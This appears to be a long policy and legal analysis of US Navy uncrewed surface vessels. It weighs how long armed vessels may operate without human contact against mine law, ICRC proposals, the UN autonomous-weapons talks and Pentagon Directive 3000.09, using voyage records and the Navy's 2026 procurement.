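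The statement describes an intention, and neither official explained how it would work under attack. Gassler said at the hearing that the Navy was aiming for about 30 medium vessels in its first purchase and about 70 in all, so a few crewed ships might have to keep in touch with many of them over a wide area.

The written statement also compares uncrewed systems to the Scouting Force, the cruisers and destroyers that searched ahead of the American battle fleet before and during the Second World War. Scouts are useful because they are far from the main body, but that distance also makes them hard to command. Evans faced this problem in 1906 and proposed putting two ships at each station on the scouting line and moving the main body with the line so that it always stayed fairly close. Satellites have since removed most of the range problem, but an enemy can attack them and jam their signals.

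Jamming doesn't always succeed. In a second exercise in 1906, two American battleships tried to stop an opposing force's scouts from reporting to the Maryland, which represented their main body. From a few miles away, the battleships could interfere with what the Maryland received, but the scouts could still read most of what it sent, and the umpires decided that the jamming had failed. A large caveat is that both jamming ships, Howeth reports, had trouble with their radios in the tropical heat.

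The more serious objection is that the crewed ship may not survive. Shephard raised it about the vessel that sailed with the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group in October 2026. Early that month Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, acknowledged that uncrewed systems' success on land in Ukraine would be hard to repeat across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. At the April hearing, no senator asked what the vessels would do if their controlling ship sank. Blumenthal did ask whether aircraft carriers could be vulnerable to undersea swarms, and Trinque agreed that an undersea vehicle could present a threat.

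Navy officials did not answer the objection in their testimony. The closest thing to a published reply is the Navy's requirement that the vessels be able to continue a mission without a link. That would keep the vessels working, but without the assurance that a crewed ship will be in control. A better reply would be to name in advance several ships that could take over. If each ship had an independent 30 percent chance of being out of action, a group with one named ship would have no controller 30 percent of the time. With three, that would fall to less than 3 percent.

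Extra controlling ships help much less when the force has to avoid transmitting. A ship that transmits orders may reveal its position, and a carrier with thousands of people aboard is a far more valuable target than the vessels it commands. If the admiral orders the whole force to stop transmitting, all three potential controllers go silent at once. Narrow beams that are hard to intercept, or an aircraft that relays messages from some distance away, could reduce the problem but not remove it. Medium vessels could also carry communications relays in their containers, which the Navy lists as a possible payload, but those relays would also have to transmit.

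Losing the controlling ship in one sense illustrates the argument that contact matters more than endurance, because the vessels' situation changes completely while their fuel stays the same. Endurance then determines how long they can operate alone. If the ship sinks on the second day and no other takes over, a group with four days of fuel can continue for two more days and a group with fourteen can continue for twelve, unless their orders are to return home.

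## The case for limiting operating time by law and policy

A navy can give a vessel enough fuel for two weeks without permitting it to use its weapons unsupervised for that long. Many governments, along with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), would limit how long a weapon may act without human review, whatever effect endurance proves to have on how much vessels decide alone. They worry that orders become outdated and that a weapon can repeat a mistake until somebody notices it. The oldest rule of this kind dates from 1907 and concerns naval mines.

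### One hour for a drifting mine

Hague Convention VIII covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1, in the US State Department's published text, allows a navy to lay an unanchored mine only if the mine becomes harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine has no such deadline, but it must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. The article also requires torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed.

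The delegates allowed anchored mines more time because they stay where they are. Suppose the current runs at one knot in an unpredictable direction. After an hour, a drifting mine could be anywhere in a circle of about 3 square nautical miles. After a day the circle covers about 1,800, and after ten days about 181,000. An anchored mine threatens the same small patch of water on the tenth day as on the first. In effect, the delegates let a weapon operate for a long time if it stayed in one place, and limited weapons that could move to a very short life because the area they might threaten grew so quickly.

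Navies that laid anchored mines still had to take precautions for peaceful shipping, do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time, and announce the danger zone if they stopped watching it. But the announcement could wait until military needs permitted it, which left much of the timing to the navy's judgement.

An armed USV could resemble either kind of mine. A vessel whose software keeps it inside a sector 20 nautical miles square stays within 400 square nautical miles however long it patrols, while one allowed to roam at 12 knots could be 1,440 nautical miles away after five days. The closest equivalent to the rule for anchored mines would be to lock the weapons whenever the vessel leaves its sector or can no longer determine its position. The sector would also have to limit where the targets are, because a vessel with a missile that reaches 100 nautical miles, a figure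 chosen for illustration, could hit ships across about 40,000 square nautical miles without leaving its sector.

The convention is legally weak. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College, finds that it has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, partly because it binds the parties to a war only if all of them have joined it. It also leaves out modern influence mines, which respond to a ship's sound or magnetic field, so it wouldn't cover the CAPTOR, let alone an uncrewed vessel. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as binding.

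### The Red Cross committee's argument

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of ship. The user therefore doesn't know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

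The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives a demanding reading of existing law. Under this reading, humans have to judge whether an attack is lawful and can't hand that judgement to a machine. Since they can't assess the particular strike, they must assess every strike that could happen across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes after activation. That means anticipating an hour of shipping traffic if the weapon is active for an hour, but ferries, fishing fleets, rescues and perhaps a surrender if it is active for five days.

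The ICRC concludes that such an assessment is possible only under strict constraints, and it wants a treaty to impose them. The treaty would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It would limit how long, over what area and at what scale other autonomous weapons can operate, allow their use only where no civilians are present, and require people to supervise them and be able to intervene in time. The ICRC doesn't propose a specific number of hours for the time limit.

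The definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes much of what a vessel group does. Navigating autonomously doesn't by itself make a vessel an autonomous weapon, so a medium vessel could cross the Pacific on its own without any of that time counting toward a limit. Time counts only while the software is allowed to choose a target and attack it.

A permission to attack goes out of date faster for some targets than for others. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes. A merchant ship could change roles in the same way during a patrol. The risk is much lower for a warship, which is a military objective "by nature", although a warship can still surrender. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to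 targets that are military objectives by nature. This restriction would suit navies better than most other armed forces, and it weakens the case for a very short time limit on attacks against warships.

### What the Geneva talks have produced

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a mandate that member states agreed on in 2013. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over the work.

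The group's drafts have explicitly mentioned duration. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which gives the state of the negotiations on 18 December 2025, provides that states "should" ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects. One suggested means is to restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. Another paragraph calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time, or that deactivate or destroy themselves. The draft gives no figures for these limits, and the group described its agreement on the text as provisional.

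On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final report by consensus, but the December wording may not have survived intact. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained soon afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the text had lost important paragraphs. The July draft had already dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature, which the ICRC regretted.

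The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. Aurel Sari argued in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this leaves the boundaries of a system unclear. In a network, one unit may detect a target, another confirm it and a third attack, and these roles may change from hour to hour. This makes it hard to decide when a time limit for a vessel group should start. If one vessel's permission to attack expires while it is still passing target data to another, the group as a whole remains as dangerous as before.

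States also disagree about how much supervision the report requires. According to a United Nations transcript of the session's last day, Turkey understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits a human had authorized beforehand, without requiring constant direct control in every phase of use. Russia told the later meeting that each state could choose its own forms of human control. Under either reading, a commander could approve a five-day silent patrol in advance.

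The review conference in November 2026 did not turn the report into a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The CCW works by consensus among its 128 states, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules. The conference's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). These talks are therefore unlikely to produce a binding limit on duration before 2029, if at all.

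### The Pentagon's rule on engagements

The United States already has a kind of time limit in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Systems must complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A system that can't do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The original 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe. The Pentagon added the geographic area when it rewrote the directive in January 2023, which brought the rule closer to the logic of the mine convention.

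The clause lets commanders set the number of hours, and it applies to engagements. A lawyer could read "engagement" narrowly, as the time from choosing a target to the end of the attack, or broadly, as the whole time the system is searching with permission to fire. On the narrow reading, five days of searching followed by a 20-minute attack counts as 20 minutes. The ICRC would count all five days, because it looks at how long the weapon is active. The narrow reading and the ICRC's approach differ most for weapons that search for a long time before attacking, as a patrolling vessel would.

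Another provision covers weapons that may strike only targets a person has chosen. If an uncrewed vessel carrying such a weapon loses contact, the weapon must not choose new targets.

Weapons that choose their own targets generally need approval from senior officials twice, before development begins and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

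The Autonomous Warfare Command announced in September 2026 doesn't by itself change this list. A new command can request a weapon, test it and write orders for its use, but taking over the approvals would require an amendment to the directive or a separate decision by the Pentagon's leaders. Since the defence act for fiscal year 2024, Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days. The command could still matter a great deal in practice, because whoever writes the orders also sets the "intentions" on which the time limit depends.

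### Ten days at sea, five of them silent

Suppose four armed medium vessels leave on a ten-day patrol. They report normally until noon on day three, then stop transmitting until noon on day eight, although they can still receive messages. Their orders allow them to attack certain types of enemy warship inside a fixed area. On day six, one of them detects a ship, spends 18 minutes identifying it, and fires a missile that arrives 90 seconds later.

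The patrol lasts 240 hours, the silence 120 hours and the attack about 20 minutes. The rules treat these periods very differently.

| Rule | Legal force here | Ten-day patrol | Five silent days | 20-minute attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII | None, since the vessels aren't contact mines | No limit | By analogy, no fixed limit inside a set area; one hour if free to roam | By analogy, a missile that misses must become harmless |
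| ICRC proposals | None yet, though the ICRC derives the duty to assess strikes from existing law | No limit on sailing | Limited duration, area and scale, under human supervision | Lawful on an assessment made in advance |
| December 2025 UN draft | None | No limit on sailing | States should restrict duration, area and number of engagements | Counts towards any limit on engagements |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds US forces as policy | No limit | No stated limit, but senior approval for autonomous targeting | Must finish within the intended time and area, or stop |

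None of these rules would forbid the ten days at sea. A conflict arises only if the vessels are allowed to attack during the silent period. If the commander locks the weapons at noon on day three and unlocks them on day eight, the group can spend those five days watching ships and still comply with every rule in the table.

If the weapons stay unlocked, the ICRC's supervision requirement is probably the hardest to meet, because the commander can't see what the vessels are about to attack. The directive is easier to satisfy, as long as the senior officials have approved the system. Its exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels wouldn't help during the silence, because it applies only if an operator supervises those weapons. If an attack began to exceed its intended time or area, the vessel would have to stop the attack or break its silence to ask for instructions.

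How an order defines its target also affects how much the system decides alone. Before the expert group adopted its report, its chair distinguished between a particular formation that planners had identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses. An order to attack any frigate of a given type clearly leaves the system within the UN description of an autonomous weapon, but an order to attack three named frigates that a human found on day two may not. The second order limits the system's discretion far more than a shorter patrol would, although the frigates could be hundreds of miles away by day six.

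A commander could also make the permission expire every 12 hours unless a broadcast renews it. The vessels could receive renewals without breaking radio silence, and ten renewals would cover the five days. If a ceasefire began, or headquarters stopped sending for any reason, the weapons would lock within 12 hours instead of staying live until day eight. The 120 hours would still count as unmonitored. An enemy could disarm the group by jamming the broadcasts, so a navy in a major war might well choose a longer interval.

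### Command of a vessel with nobody aboard

The law of the sea doesn't limit how long a warship can operate, but its definition of a warship assumes continuous command. Under Article 29 of the Law of the Sea Convention, a warship belongs to a state's armed forces, bears marks of its nationality and is under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears on the service list. It must also be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The United States hasn't joined that convention, but it belongs to the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which has nearly the same definition.

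An uncrewed vessel can meet the first two conditions by being registered and painted with the required markings. The command condition is harder but seems manageable, since Article 29 doesn't require the officer to be aboard. The crew condition is the most difficult, because a vessel with nobody aboard literally has no crew. But its purpose is to make people under military discipline answerable for what the ship does, and if it is read that way, operators at a control station could fulfil it.

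Whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a warship affects what it may lawfully do. Warships can board a ship suspected of piracy, and the traditional law of naval warfare reserves attacks on enemy shipping largely for warships and military aircraft. The limit on attacks grew out of the effort to abolish privateers, private ships that governments licensed to raid enemy trade. Warship status matters less for protection from seizure in peacetime, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also gives immunity on the high seas to other ships that a government uses only for non-commercial service.

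On the ten-day patrol, the commanding officer might be aboard a destroyer 300 miles away. That officer chose the silence, can end it and remains responsible for the orders, so it is reasonable to say the vessels are still under command on day six. That claim would be much weaker if the destroyer had sunk on day four with no named successor, even though the vessels would be doing the same thing.

Some lawyers might avoid the problem by treating the vessels as weapons launched by a crewed warship, like torpedoes. But this would make the time limits more awkward for the navy, because if the whole vessel is a weapon, it is easier to argue that the attack began when it left the pier.

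### Why not just pick a number?

An obvious objection is that any number of hours would be arbitrary. Suppose that civilian ships come within reach of the group at a rate of *r* per hour and that the software mistakes each one for a target with probability *p*. Over *T* hours, the expected number of mistaken attacks is

*r* × *p* × *T*

If the group met one civilian ship every two hours and mistakenly attacked one in a thousand (both figures are invented), it would make an average of 0.06 mistaken attacks over the five silent days. In a strait with ten times the traffic, it would reach that average in 12 hours. A single legal time limit would therefore be too strict in one place or too loose in the other.

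A limit on risk would fit better in principle, but nobody knows *p* well for a war that hasn't happened, and the side that wants to send the vessels would usually estimate it. The errors may also be related. If the software misreads one ferry, it could misread the same ferry every morning, and all four vessels would probably share the fault. A limit on hours is cruder but harder to argue around. The exact number of hours would be arbitrary, as speed limits are, but that looks like a reason to vary the limit with traffic rather than to have none. A limit on the number of attacks would also help, because it restricts the damage even when the estimate of *p* is badly wrong.

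Verification is a more serious problem. An inspector can open a mine and look at its timer, but a vessel's time limit may be a line of software that its owner can change in an afternoon. Another navy watching a silent vessel can't tell whether it has permission to fire. Governments are unlikely to let foreigners examine the code. Turkey said in September that the UN report shouldn't oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Records stored aboard could show afterwards whether a vessel had obeyed its limit, but only if somebody recovered the vessel and its owner released the records.

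This makes a treaty limit hard to enforce between rivals, but a navy can still enforce one on itself. Its own investigators can read the records, and its officers have a strong interest in knowing that a weapon will stop when they expect it to. For the next few years, a time limit is probably more practical in rules like those in Directive 3000.09 than in a treaty, but the government that wrote such rules can also waive or rewrite them.

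The last objection is that a time limit achieves nothing where there is nobody to harm. If *r* is zero in the formula, the expected number of mistaken attacks is zero however long the patrol lasts. Restricting the group to empty water would then do more good than shortening its patrol, and the treatment of anchored mines supports that view to some extent. But a commander knows only that an area was empty when somebody last checked. A yacht at 6 knots can cross 40 miles of open sea in less than seven hours, and a group that stays silent for five days can't report the yacht's arrival during that time.

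## How long US Navy vessels have operated, and how much of it unwatched

The US Navy's uncrewed prototypes have crossed the Pacific, and small sail-driven boats working for the Navy have patrolled the Red Sea for more than six months. The Navy and its contractors publish distances, durations and the share of a voyage that software steered, but they mostly have not disclosed how long any vessel went without a human who could see it and intervene. For the main voyages, they have not published the longest period out of contact.

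### Who runs the vessels

The Navy has formed three squadrons for its USVs since 2022. Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron (USVRON) 1 began as a division, a smaller unit that pairs some vessels with the people who operate and maintain them. It runs the medium and large prototypes, including Sea Hunter, Seahawk and Ranger. USVRON 3 followed in May 2024. Its job is to work out how uncrewed boats can operate with the rest of the fleet, as Ziezulewicz reported in *Meet the Navy's newest sea drone squadron* (2024).

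USVRON 7, which the Navy established in San Diego in April 2025, oversees small boats such as the GARC. Its teams include robotics warfare specialists, a new enlisted occupation covering the boats' navigation software, data systems and maintenance, according to Millar in *Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 7 Established!* (2026). The squadron expects to work where communications are poor or an enemy denies them, according to its mission statement. Its first commander, Matthew Martinez, still called sailors "our center of gravity". Many people work on each uncrewed boat, and the number of boats each person watches at once would be a better measure of supervision than the size of the squadron, but Millar doesn't give that number.

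### The main voyages

The first three rows of the table rely on Pentagon and Navy announcements, and the others mostly on builders' statements and press reports. A dash means there is no firm public figure. The table leaves out what would be the most useful column, the longest period without contact, because that figure has not been published for any row.

| Voyage | Distance (nautical miles) | Duration | People aboard | Who watched, and from where |
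|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger, Gulf Coast to California, 2020 | Over 4,700 | – | Yes, at least in the Panama Canal | Operators ashore |
| Nomad, same route, 2021 | 4,421 | – | Yes, at least in the Panama Canal | Navy operations centre ashore |
| Four vessels, Pacific exercise, 2023–24 | 46,651 between them | Five months, with port calls | – | Navy operators, at least partly ashore |
| Defiant, sea trials from 2025 | – | – | None, by design | – |
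| T38 Devil Ray, off California, 2026 | About 400 out, then back | 192 hours | None | –, but no escort boats |
| Sea Hunter, Pearl Harbor to San Diego, 2026 | Over 2,000 | – | – | – |
| Vessel with the Theodore Roosevelt group, 2026 | – | Began in late September or on 8 October | – | The strike group, through its command network |

The Pacific exercise has the largest distance and the longest duration, but neither figure is for a single unbroken voyage. Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Ranger and Mariner, another Overlord vessel, left in August 2023 and returned the following January, although Navy Times' *US Navy selects companies for at sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026) dates the deployment to 2024. The vessels averaged about 11,700 nautical miles each. At 12 knots, that is 40 days of sailing out of roughly 160, so they spent much of the exercise in port, waiting or moving slowly. The exercise tested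 logistics and repairs more than it tested whether the vessels could operate continuously for five months.

Escorts also make the older records harder to interpret. In 2019 Leidos, which built Sea Hunter, announced that the vessel had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew. Technicians from an escort vessel had boarded briefly to check the electrical and propulsion systems. An escort close enough to send technicians aboard could also watch and intervene, so very little of what the software did on that trip was unmonitored.

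The T38 voyage is the clearest case of a powered vessel operating physically alone. A Navy test range in California sent the T38, an 11.5-metre catamaran made by MARTAC, into the Pacific for eight days with nobody aboard and no chase boat, according to Shephard's *SOF Week 2026* (2026). At an illustrative speed of 10 knots, the trip out and back would have taken 80 hours, leaving more than four days on station. The boat ran on one of its two engines for two days to extend its time on station, and met waves of up to three metres.

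Although the T38 was alone at sea, an operator could have watched it continuously. The boat can use line-of-sight radio, mobile phone networks and satellites, including Starlink. At 400 nautical miles from land, only the satellite links would normally reach shore, but one of those is enough for continuous watching. The boat also had little to decide while it held a designated position, collected data and came home. Shephard called the mission a record, but that can only be true for boats of this kind, since Saildrones have stayed out much longer.

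Defiant, a test ship from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was designed to operate without humans ever being on board, TWZ notes. Because there is no safety crew to account for, a long voyage by Defiant would be better evidence than another one by Ranger, if DARPA also released the contact log.

### What "97 percent autonomous" measures

The Pentagon said that Ranger made 97 percent of its 2020 voyage in autonomous mode, and gave a figure of 98 percent for Nomad. These figures measure how much of a voyage the vessel steered itself, not how much of it went unwatched. A person can watch a whole voyage without touching the controls, as a pilot watches an autopilot.

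Suppose a vessel sails for 400 hours and its software steers for 388 of them, or 97 percent. If operators have a working link throughout, the unmonitored time is zero. If the link fails for 40 hours while the software is steering, the unmonitored time is 40 hours, but the voyage is still 97 percent autonomous. The percentage shows only that the vessel steered itself unwatched for at most 388 hours, and that limit is too high to be useful.

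People steered the Overlord vessels through the Panama Canal by hand during their transits. If a safety crew stayed aboard for the rest of each voyage, the vessels spent essentially no time unmonitored, because the crew could keep watch and take control even if every radio failed. The transits are still good evidence that the software could hold a course and avoid traffic for thousands of miles.

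The percentage also says little about how much the software decided alone. It appears to count distance, so a mile of empty ocean counts the same as a mile through a fishing fleet. Three percent of 4,700 nautical miles is about 140, and the canal is only about 44 miles long, so people presumably took over somewhere else as well. It would be more useful to know where and why they did. If most of those miles were near harbours, the software handled open water well and the crew followed ordinary caution, but if they came in short bursts at sea, each burst may mark a situation the software couldn't handle.

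Leidos's running totals have the same weakness, because they don't separate watched hours from unwatched ones or show how long individual trips were. The company counts more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of autonomous operation across its vessels and software, in a statement carried by Seapower Magazine's *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026). The hours add up to about 580 days over more than a decade, which is a lot of experience for such a new technology.

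### The vessel with the Theodore Roosevelt

The Navy still hasn't named the vessel that sailed with the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group, but it is very probably Seahawk. Leidos announced on 8 September that Seahawk was operating with the group, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). The Navy had also released pictures of Seahawk practising refuelling behind the destroyer Chafee, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). Navy spokespeople would not identify the model for Vincent's *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (2026), and a Leidos source referred the question to the Navy.

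The departure date is uncertain. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, gave 8 October, but other accounts put the carrier's departure from San Diego in late September. A Navy photograph shows the carrier entering port at Yokosuka, Japan, on 16 October. The crossing is roughly 4,900 nautical miles, so leaving on 8 October would have meant averaging about 28 knots for a week. Late September looks more plausible, at least for the carrier. Nobody has disclosed whether the uncrewed vessel kept pace, sailed ahead or followed.

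This deployment could become the best evidence on the whole question, because a prototype is working with a real force that is heading for the Middle East. The information Leidos has released suggests that Seahawk is closely supervised. It operates within the strike group's communications and command framework, and it can switch to other links to stay under control if its main one fails. It can also follow waypoints without GPS. These features help the vessel stay on its assigned route and in contact, but they don't prepare it to make its own decisions for a week.

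Refuelling also affects how long such a vessel stays alone. Seahawk carries 14,000 gallons of fuel, and a complete refill would take seven minutes at the 2,000 gallons a minute that the Navy requires of its next medium vessels. Refuelling at sea could extend a vessel's endurance from weeks to months, but each refill also brings it close to a crewed ship, where people can inspect it and change its orders. A long deployment with regular refuelling may therefore have shorter unwatched periods than one long trip on a single tank.

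Cao called the vessel a force multiplier and invited the audience to "imagine having more guns out there". Seahawk was unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021, and the Navy has not disclosed whether it carries weapons now. Whether it is armed affects the risks more than how many days it spends at sea, because an unarmed sensor platform that loses contact for three days is mainly a navigation hazard.

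### Saildrones and the Iranian seizures

The longest recorded American patrols by uncrewed vessels were made by boats that had almost nothing to decide. In 2021 the Navy's Fifth Fleet, based in Bahrain, created Task Force 59 to try out uncrewed systems. It soon began using the Saildrone Explorer, a boat about seven metres long that moves by wind, powers its sensors with solar panels and can stay at sea for up to a year. The company Saildrone operates the boats under contract, and the Navy uses the data they collect. A boat typically loiters in an assigned area, photographs passing ships and sends data back by satellite.

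On the night of 29 August 2022, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard support ship, the Shahid Baziar, began towing a Saildrone in the Gulf. The Fifth Fleet sent the patrol ship Thunderbolt and a helicopter, and the Iranians let the boat go about four hours later. Three days later, the Iranian frigate Jamaran lifted two more Saildrones from the southern Red Sea. Two American destroyers, Nitze and Delbert D. Black, responded with helicopters, and the Iranian crew put the boats back in the water the next morning. The US Navy later said that the boats' cameras were missing.

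Operators could follow events in outline because the boats report their position and send images by satellite, but they could do very little through the boats themselves. A Saildrone is unarmed and usually sails at a few knots, so it can't escape a ship, and it can't follow a new course while being towed. The crews of warships within a few hours' travel intervened instead.

These seizures show that it can be hard to decide whether a vessel's time at sea is monitored. An operator with a working link could intervene while a Saildrone was sailing freely, but could only watch once the Iranians had it in tow. If the nearest warship had been two days away, the operator could have watched the theft over the same satellite link but not stopped it. For a vessel that others may want to seize, monitoring therefore depends on the distance to friendly ships as well as on the radio. A boat that stays out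 for months will probably spend some of that time far from help.

The Navy said the two Saildrones in the Red Sea had been in the area for more than 200 days without incident. That is over 4,800 hours, 25 times as long as the T38's mission. In practice they had little discretion, only a patrol area and a camera. If longer endurance by itself led commanders to grant more discretion, Saildrones should have had more than any other American vessel. This is fairly strong evidence that a vessel can have long endurance without much discretion, although that is easiest to show with an unarmed boat on a peacetime patrol.

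American armed USVs have less of a track record. In July 2026 three Corsairs, 24-foot boats made by Saronic, took part in strikes on Iranian naval facilities at Bandar Abbas. US Central Command called it the first combat use of American sea drones, according to Schuler in *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2026). Schuler doesn't report how long the boats were out or who steered them. A month earlier, a Corsair had picked up two Army aviators whose helicopter had crashed off Oman. The rescue shows that an uncrewed vessel can sometimes help people in the water, but not that software would have chosen to stop for them, because the Navy was operating that Corsair.

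### What the Navy asked for in March 2026

The Navy's March 2026 requirements for medium vessels (MUSVs) separate mandatory capabilities from desired ones. The mandatory capabilities include going radio silent on command, operating by day and night under the COLREGs, performing predefined behaviours, and obeying keep-out and keep-in zones. Five days of pre-planned manoeuvres without a connection and a remote emergency stop are listed only as desired capabilities, TWZ reported.

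The zones directly limit what a vessel can decide alone. A keep-out zone might cover a neighbour's territorial waters or a shipping lane, and a keep-in zone confines the vessel to its patrol area. The Navy expects periods without a link, and the zones it requires still work then because the vessel's software stores the boundaries. But a zone restricts only where a vessel goes. Within the permitted area, the group controller could still choose which contact to follow or which vessel to risk.

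The published wording sets no minimum duration for radio silence, so under a literal reading, a vessel that could operate for an hour without transmitting would comply. The only figure for time operating alone is five days, and that requirement is optional. It is also harder in one respect, because "without communication connection" suggests that the vessel could not receive even a recall order.

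Five days without contact is 120 hours, but a vessel traveling at 25 knots covers the mandatory 2,500 nautical miles in 100. At that speed, a vessel that only just met the range requirement would run out of fuel 20 hours before the five days ended. At 20 knots the same distance would take 125 hours, and the fuel saved by slowing down would extend that further. The comparison shows that the Navy has at least considered vessels that are out of contact for an entire mission.

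Their tasks in that time would be modest. "Pre-planned manoeuvres" suggests that a human would choose a route and perhaps a search pattern before departure, and the software would handle traffic along the way. On paper, then, the Navy's longest stated period of isolation comes with some of its narrowest orders. This fits the view that how much a vessel decides alone depends on its orders, not its endurance. But the evidence is limited, because Rebecca Gassler, then the Navy's acquisition chief for robotic systems, said that the actual missions were classified and that some needed more complex autonomy than others.

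It seems stranger that the Navy treated an emergency stop as a bonus rather than a requirement. It may not have insisted on one because a vessel left adrift is dangerous, and a vessel that obeys a recall or a new waypoint arguably doesn't need a separate stop. But those commands go through the same software that might be malfunctioning. A stop that cuts fuel to the engines through a simpler circuit would still work if the navigation program had failed.

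Automatic reports on the vessel's condition are also desired rather than mandatory. A vessel could therefore meet every mandatory item without alerting anyone ashore to an overheating engine. Builders will almost certainly include such reports, since customers want them. The list may also have changed. The U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV) Family of Systems (FoS) Program* (2026), a solicitation notice, records revisions to the statement of work and the test plan in April.

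The Navy also invited proposals under which a contractor would own and operate the vessels, as Saildrone does. The person at the control station might then be a company employee, with a naval officer overseeing the contract. This arrangement could work well for surveillance, but it would be awkward for an armed vessel because a warship must be under the command of a commissioned officer.

### What the summer trials tested

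The Navy chose seven companies for at-sea trials in May 2026 (U.S. Navy, 2026). The trials tested how well a vessel perceives its surroundings, whether it navigates by the collision rules and whether it can complete a long mission, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). Most of the public detail comes from two winning companies, which had an incentive to describe their results favourably.

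HII, a large shipbuilder, tested for 13 days in the Gulf of Mexico while the Navy monitored. In a long-endurance mission simulation, which the company called its most rigorous event, its software navigated 420 nautical miles in 28 hours and met all the success criteria, according to Seapower Magazine's *HII Wins U.S. Navy Contract for 10 ROMULUS USVs* (2026). The average speed was 15 knots, and the run lasted about a quarter of the time that the mandatory 2,500-mile voyage would take at 25 knots. It was a respectable first test, but short enough that one operator could have stayed awake throughout.

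Saronic reported a longer run, in which its 180-foot Marauder completed more than 140 scenarios in eight days of round-the-clock operation without a failure, Schuler writes. In some scenarios the vessel had to detect, track and follow other traffic without active radar, as it would have to under emission control. The company said it ran the tests back to back on the same vessel.

Marauder's eight-day trial lasted as long as the T38's 192-hour mission, but the two tests examined different things. Marauder faced 140 scenarios, about one every 80 minutes. Somebody had to arrange the other boats, start each scenario and judge the result, so people were probably watching nearly all the time. The trial therefore provides good evidence about how many situations the software can handle, but almost no evidence about what happens when nobody is there. A long silent patrol would instead involve days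 of empty sea and perhaps one unscripted event.

Neither company's account describes several vessels working as a group. The Navy was testing whether individual vessels could navigate and operate for long periods, which has to come first. Even passing all of these tests would not show how a group controller would divide four sectors among three working vessels.

On 29 September the Navy ordered 30 vessels, ten each from HII, Saronic and Galliano Marine Services, for about $1.2 billion, or an average of $40 million each. The first are due before fiscal year 2027 ends on 30 September 2027. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026) reports that four other companies also completed the trials but received no production order. The Navy's announcement didn't include any minimum time out of contact for the vessels.

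Further tests should follow before the Navy accepts the vessels. Gassler said in March that some companies would demonstrate their software on substitute boats. A finished vessel would therefore have to repeat the full endurance test, complete any extra missions the fleet had requested, and repeat the autonomy tests with the production boat's controls. Repeating the tests is sensible because software that steers one hull well may miscalculate how long another takes to turn. The Navy also opened a second phase of integration and testing to industry on 23 September. Either stage would be a good opportunity to measure unmonitored time, since the builders will be recording the link anyway.

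### Will the machinery last long enough for this to matter?

Worry about software may be premature. Ships break down often, crews spend much of their time fixing them, and a vessel with nobody aboard may need a tow long before its controller has to make an important decision. Congress evidently shares some of this concern about breakdowns, since the 720-hour test without maintenance comes from its defence act for fiscal year 2026.

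A simple model shows how demanding the test is. Suppose a vessel has a serious fault once every 2,000 hours on average, and that faults occur at random at a constant rate. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without a fault is

e^(−*t*/2,000)

The chance that one such vessel runs for 720 hours, or 30 days, without a fault is 70 percent. If five sail together and their faults are independent, the chance that all five last 30 days without a fault is 0.70 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent.

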